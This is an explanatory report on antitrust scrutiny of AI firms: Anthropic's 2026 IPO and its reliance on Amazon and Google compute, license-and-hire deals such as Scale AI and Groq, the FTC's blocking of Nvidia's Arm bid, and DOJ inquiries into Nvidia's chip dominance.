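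Anthropic began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026. It was the first major AI developer to do so, and the offering raised a record $81 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), republished from the Associated Press. Amazon and Google remain shareholders, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts their combined stake after the offering at about 28 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that their holdings were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price.

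These shares give Amazon and Google little formal power, and the two companies do not appear to control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold a class of stock that generally has no vote. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board.

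The dependence on computing is much harder to dismiss. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months. Before the offering, it had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's share of the proceeds, about $79 billion, would bring that to roughly $210 billion, less than a quarter of what it has committed to spend. The listing makes Anthropic less reliant on cloud providers for money, but it will spend much of the new money on computing from them.

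Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over the next decade. That is many times the $8 billion Amazon had invested in it by the time of the FTC staff report, so most of the money will have to come from customers and other investors. Circular spending therefore explains less of the relationship than it did in 2023.

Having several suppliers protects Anthropic if one of them refuses to serve it, but moving work between them is slow. FTC staff noted that developers can rent Amazon's and Google's own AI chips only through those companies' clouds, and that software written for one type of chip may need rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and, judging by its public code, was still moving 17 months later. Alternative suppliers such as SpaceX and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic in AI.

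Amazon also has good reasons to keep Anthropic healthy. It earns money from Anthropic's cloud spending, resells its models and owns part of the company. Fortune reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in the first quarter of 2026. Cutting off Anthropic's computing would damage both this income and the value of the stake. The more realistic concern is that Amazon, with or without voting rights, would compete less aggressively against Anthropic or give it better terms than it gives developers in which it has no stake.

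### License-and-hire deals

In other deals, a large company hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with the AI developer Inflection in March 2024. Inflection's founders and 70 employees left for Microsoft, which paid $620 million to license the start-up's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning policy group. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Three months later, the founders and about two-thirds of the employees of Adept, another AI start-up, moved to Amazon.

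Companies must report large mergers to the government in advance, and antitrust agencies can sue to block them. A deal that combines a non-exclusive license with job offers often falls outside that system. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), from the law firm Mintz, describes such deals as a way to secure scarce AI talent, often without a formal merger review.

Hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology can have nearly the same effect as acquiring it if the people who leave were its main asset. The start-up may continue to exist legally but no longer be able to develop new models. There are also legitimate reasons for such deals. Engineers are free to change jobs, investors in a struggling start-up may recover their money, and a non-exclusive license leaves the start-up free to sell its technology to others. The competitive harm therefore depends on how strong the start-up's prospects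 were before its staff left.

Economic Liberties has objected to at least one related deal. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Public Citizen's *FTC Should Investigate Meta’s Acquisition of Scale AI* reports that Economic Liberties and ten other groups asked the FTC to investigate. They argued that the deal was in effect a vertical acquisition, because it turned an independent supplier to the whole industry into one that served Meta. This argument is closer to the foreclosure argument in *The Courage to Learn* than to Economic Liberties' complaint about cloud providers, since Meta was not investing in a customer for its computing.

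Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, announced in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine such deals to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) then urged the FTC and the Justice Department to review these arrangements as mergers. They named the Scale AI deal, Google's hiring of the founders of the coding start-up Windsurf and Nvidia's agreement with the chip company Groq.

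Ferguson announced only an examination, not a lawsuit or a new reporting rule. Economic Liberties does not appear to have commented on it publicly, but the examination fits the group's long-standing view that enforcers should look at what a deal does rather than what the companies call it.

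## How Nvidia's position in AI chips can shut out rivals

Economic Liberties has addressed chips most fully in its comments on Nvidia's failed $40 billion bid for the British chip designer Arm. Matt Stoller discussed the deal in December 2021 and February 2022, while Miller led the group, and again in September 2023, after she had left for the FTC.

### The bid for Arm

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to companies that make chips, including Apple, Samsung, Amazon and Nvidia. Its main designs are for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in phones and servers. According to the FTC (2021), people in the industry called Arm "Switzerland" because it licensed its designs on neutral terms. Customers shared confidential plans with Arm because they needed its help to design and debug their products.

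On December 2, 2021, the FTC's commissioners voted 4-0 to sue to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. They alleged that the deal would give Nvidia the ability and incentive to weaken competitors in three markets: processors for driver-assistance systems, advanced networking chips for data centers, and Arm-based CPUs for cloud providers. They also alleged that Nvidia would gain access to its competitors' secrets, and that Arm might drop innovations that threatened Nvidia's business.

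In the American Economic Liberties Project's statement that day, Stoller said the merger would let Nvidia "dominate the semiconductor industry by foreclosing its competitors" from Arm's designs. His claim went further than the FTC's, which covered three markets and did not include GPUs for AI.

Nvidia dropped its bid for Arm in February 2022, six months before the trial was due. Stoller argued in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Nvidia-Arm Deal Showcases FTC’s New View on Vertical Mergers* (2022) that enforcers were becoming less tolerant of vertical mergers. He counted three challenges to such mergers under Biden and said the FTC had "challenged and blocked" this one. But no judge ruled on the case, so it set no precedent. The FTC had also worked with competition agencies in the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and its lawsuit may not have been the only reason Nvidia withdrew.

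### When withholding Arm's designs would pay

If Nvidia owned Arm and refused to license a competitor, it would lose Arm's royalties but might win some of the competitor's customers. Let r be the royalty lost on each chip the competitor fails to sell, d the share of those sales that Nvidia captures, and m Nvidia's profit margin on each chip. Refusing pays if

d × m > r

Suppose, for illustration, that the royalty is $50 per chip and Nvidia's margin is $5,000. If the competitor would have sold 100,000 chips, refusing to license costs Nvidia $5 million in royalties. Nvidia earns that back by winning just 1,000 of those sales, so refusing is profitable once d exceeds 1 percent. If Nvidia won a fifth of the sales, it would make $100 million on them. An independent Arm would lose the $5 million and gain nothing in return, because it sells no competing chips.

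The result depends on the gap between the royalty and the margin. If Nvidia earned only $200 a chip, it would need to capture more than 25 percent of the lost sales. The danger is therefore greatest for expensive products such as data center chips.

Refusal would be less attractive if the competitor could switch to another design. If the competitor still sold 90,000 of its 100,000 chips, Arm would lose royalties on all 100,000, but Nvidia could compete for only the 10,000 lost sales and would have to win more than 10 percent of them to come out ahead. Existing contracts would also limit what Nvidia could withhold. If phone makers feared the same treatment and left Arm, the lost royalties could outweigh Nvidia's gains in data centers.

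Instead of refusing outright, Nvidia could give competitors new designs a few months late or assign them fewer engineers, and keep collecting royalties on the chips they still sold. Contracts can't easily rule out such behavior, and outsiders may struggle to detect it. This made the FTC's theory plausible, although the agency never had to prove it.

### Whether events proved the FTC right

When Arm sold shares to the public in September 2023, Stoller said in an American Economic Liberties Project statement that the sale and "Nvidia's recent boom" validated the FTC's decision. Share prices are poor evidence for this because they reflect expected profits, and a lack of competition can make those profits large.

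Arm's financial health weakens one argument for the merger. Nvidia and Arm told the British authority that a company that only licensed designs was at a serious disadvantage. When the deal collapsed, Arm and its owner, SoftBank, announced plans to take Arm public and forecast "record revenues and record profits," as the FTC noted. They had reason to sound optimistic because they were promoting a share sale, but Arm evidently did not need Nvidia to survive.

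The FTC's main achievement was to keep Arm's designs under a neutral owner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use them in CPUs for their own data centers. Nvidia has built what Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* calls a "burgeoning CPU business" without owning Arm. Nobody can know how Nvidia would have treated the other companies if it had owned Arm.

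Nvidia already led in GPUs when the FTC sued, and it went on to dominate AI chips, which the lawsuit was not meant to prevent. An earlier acquisition probably mattered more. In 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, a maker of high-speed networking equipment, for $6.9 billion. Naked Capitalism (2025), a finance blog, describes how this let Nvidia sell data centers both the GPUs and the network that makes them work together. The agreement predates Economic Liberties. It is arguably a better example than Arm of why the group wants enforcers to act early, although few people in 2019 could have foreseen how important those networks would become.

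### Nvidia's market share and its competitors

Senator Warren's office (2026) puts Nvidia's share of high-end data center GPUs at roughly 90 percent. Bloomberg's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History* puts its share of AI accelerators, the wider group of chips that speed up AI work, at about 92 percent. FitzGerald (2026), in the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter*, puts its share of AI chips at about 85 percent.

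Such estimates vary partly because some include chips that cloud providers design for themselves. In 2024 ThePrint reported that Nvidia had roughly 80 percent of the market if those chips are counted and nearly 100 percent if they are not. Almost all of Nvidia's competition therefore came from cloud providers, which were also among its largest customers.

Cloud providers have a strong reason to design their own chips. FitzGerald puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 73.4 percent. At that rate, a cloud provider that spends $10 billion on Nvidia's products pays about $7.3 billion more than they cost to make. Demand Progress' *Antitrust Concerns Loom Over Nvidia’s DC Conference* (2025) treats margins above 70 percent as a sign of abused market power. Such margins are a sign of weak price competition, but scarcity and a better product can also raise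 them, and they have to cover research.

Google first used its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in 2015. FitzGerald argues that the chip will do little to weaken Nvidia's position. That may be too pessimistic, given the capacity Anthropic has agreed to buy from Google and Amazon. But an AI developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with ones it rents from a cloud provider may become more dependent on that provider.

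Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which sells GPUs to any buyer, avoids that problem. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about 10 percent of AMD's shares for almost nothing if the companies met certain targets. The deal is evidence that a very large customer can use another supplier, but also that a competitor may have to offer a lot to win one. The 7 percent share for AMD in the senators' letter covers graphics chips for personal computers, so it is a poor measure of AMD's position in AI chips.

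Nvidia controls only part of its own chip supply. Bloomberg names three companies that Nvidia relies on, including the manufacturer TSMC, and considers each one's position about as strong as Nvidia's or stronger. TSMC also makes chips for AMD and Google, so a shortage there slows Nvidia's competitors too.

### How Nvidia allegedly keeps customers

Much of the concern is about CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD and Intel cannot use it for their own chips, so a customer that switches may have to rewrite and retest its programs. Senators Warren and Blumenthal quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough." They call this a boast about dominance. It could also be true simply because Nvidia's chips are better, since a slow chip uses space and electricity even if it is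 free.

Competitors also accuse Nvidia of using its GPUs to sell networking equipment. Daniel (2024) reports in *Here's why Nvidia's aggressive sales tactics are in the DOJ's crosshairs* that Jim Keller, who runs the rival chipmaker Tenstorrent, said customers often feel they must buy the equipment to be sure of getting GPUs. Keller had a commercial reason to complain, but he did not think the tactics were illegal. Scott Bickley, an industry analyst, told Daniel that Nvidia was "heavily encouraging" such purchases but let its biggest customers use their own equipment.

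According to Bloomberg's sources, Justice Department officials were also concerned that Nvidia penalized customers that did not use its AI chips exclusively. When chips are scarce, a supplier could penalize customers without a written contract. Suppose a customer needs 10,000 chips and could save $5 million by buying 1,000 of them from AMD for $5,000 less each. If Nvidia then delivered the other 9,000 a month late, and each would have earned $1,500 that month, the customer would lose $13.5 million. The customer might buy only from Nvidia to avoid that risk, even if nobody at Nvidia had threatened a delay. The risk shrinks once chips are plentiful.

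The American Action Forum's *The DOJ and Nvidia* reports that Huang has said Nvidia gives priority to customers that can install its chips immediately. This is a sensible way to prevent hoarding, but it also favors companies with finished data centers, and a customer that has to wait can't easily tell whether Nvidia is punishing it. Internal records of who got chips, and why, would be much better evidence than complaints from competitors.

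Nvidia has also invested in its customers. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, compared this with the circular spending that FTC staff had described between cloud providers and AI developers. A smaller chipmaker could hardly match such an offer. But the plan did not stop OpenAI from using a competitor, since it made its agreement with AMD weeks later.

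Monopoly alone does not violate US antitrust law. The American Action Forum explains that tying, which means forcing customers to buy one product to get another, can be illegal if the company has monopoly power over the product customers want and lacks a good competitive reason for tying. Daniel expected that the Justice Department would probably have to prove tying through formal contracts rather than "pressure," which would make the complaints about networking hard to pursue.

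### The 2024 investigation

In June 2024, the Justice Department took responsibility for investigating Nvidia, while the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *US antitrust enforcers will investigate leading AI companies Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI*. By August, officials had contacted several of Nvidia's competitors about complaints against it. Nvidia told reporters it "wins on merit," Fortune (2024) reported.

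Ten advocacy groups wrote to the Justice Department on July 30 in support of an investigation. In December 2024, nine groups asked state attorneys general to act as well. Economic Liberties signed neither letter and does not appear to have commented publicly on the investigation. Its earlier statements about Arm are not evidence of its views on CUDA or how Nvidia allocates chips.

*Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* (King and Nylen, 2024) reported on September 3, 2024, that the department had moved from questionnaires to subpoenas, which recipients must answer. Nvidia replied that it had checked with the department and had "not been subpoenaed." The disagreement may have been about terminology. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* pointed to civil investigative demands, which are binding requests for evidence that people often loosely call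 subpoenas. Neither kind of request is a finding of wrongdoing, and no lawsuit against Nvidia appears to have followed.

Opponents of the investigation often cite national security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The DOJ’s Ill-Conceived Nvidia Investigation* (2024) argued that the investigation undercut the government's efforts to strengthen chip production in the United States. Warren and Blumenthal argue the opposite, that the United States will fall behind China if it depends on one company. The effect of any case would depend on the remedy. For example, an order to stop penalizing AMD's customers would not reduce the number of chips Nvidia could sell, and it might help another American company.

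### The Groq deal

On December 24, 2025, Groq, a start-up that designed chips for inference (running AI models after training), announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff would join Nvidia. The license was non-exclusive, and Groq would continue under a new chief executive. The senators put the price at $20 billion, while *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives $17 billion.

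With Arm, the fear was that Nvidia would control a supplier, whereas Groq competed with Nvidia directly. Nvidia also faces more competition in inference than in other parts of the market, and Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than GPUs for running language models.

The price was nearly three times Groq's recent valuation. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Kazimirov notes that investors had valued the company at about $7 billion a few months earlier and that it had no reported plans to sell. Kazimirov finds it plausible that Nvidia wanted to remove a threat, and also plausible that it expected Groq's technology to be worth more in Nvidia's products. In March 2026, Nvidia announced an inference processor that used the technology.

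Groq can still license its designs to others, but that right is worth less without the people who would improve the designs. The Progressive Policy Institute cites reports that about 80 percent of Groq's engineering team moved to Nvidia. The senators' most specific evidence of lost competition concerns OpenAI, which had reportedly considered Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's. Its talks with Groq ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. But OpenAI had other options, and in January 2026 it signed a contract with Cerebras, another AI chip maker.

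Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang on March 19, 2026, to ask whether Nvidia had structured its Groq deal to avoid antitrust review. They cited a federal rule under which enforcers ignore arrangements designed to avoid the reporting requirement and judge the deal by its substance. Proving that purpose may be difficult. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that merger law generally depends on whether control has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. But Nvidia also paid the AI developer Poolside $6 billion for a license and hired 109 of its staff, and a pattern of such deals could help the government's case.

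The New York Times reported that the Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the Groq announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a Reuters summary in September 2026. Nvidia called Groq's story an example of "the American system working as designed." Economic Liberties does not appear to have commented on the deal, although it objected to Meta's similar arrangement with Scale AI. The investigation had no public outcome by early December 2026.

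Even if the department finds a violation, it may not be able to restore the competition Groq provided. Kazimirov notes that enforcers cannot use a court order to restrict where engineers work. Reuters reports that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. In 2025 the maximum penalty for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day. A full year at that rate would total about $19 million, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of the lower reported price.
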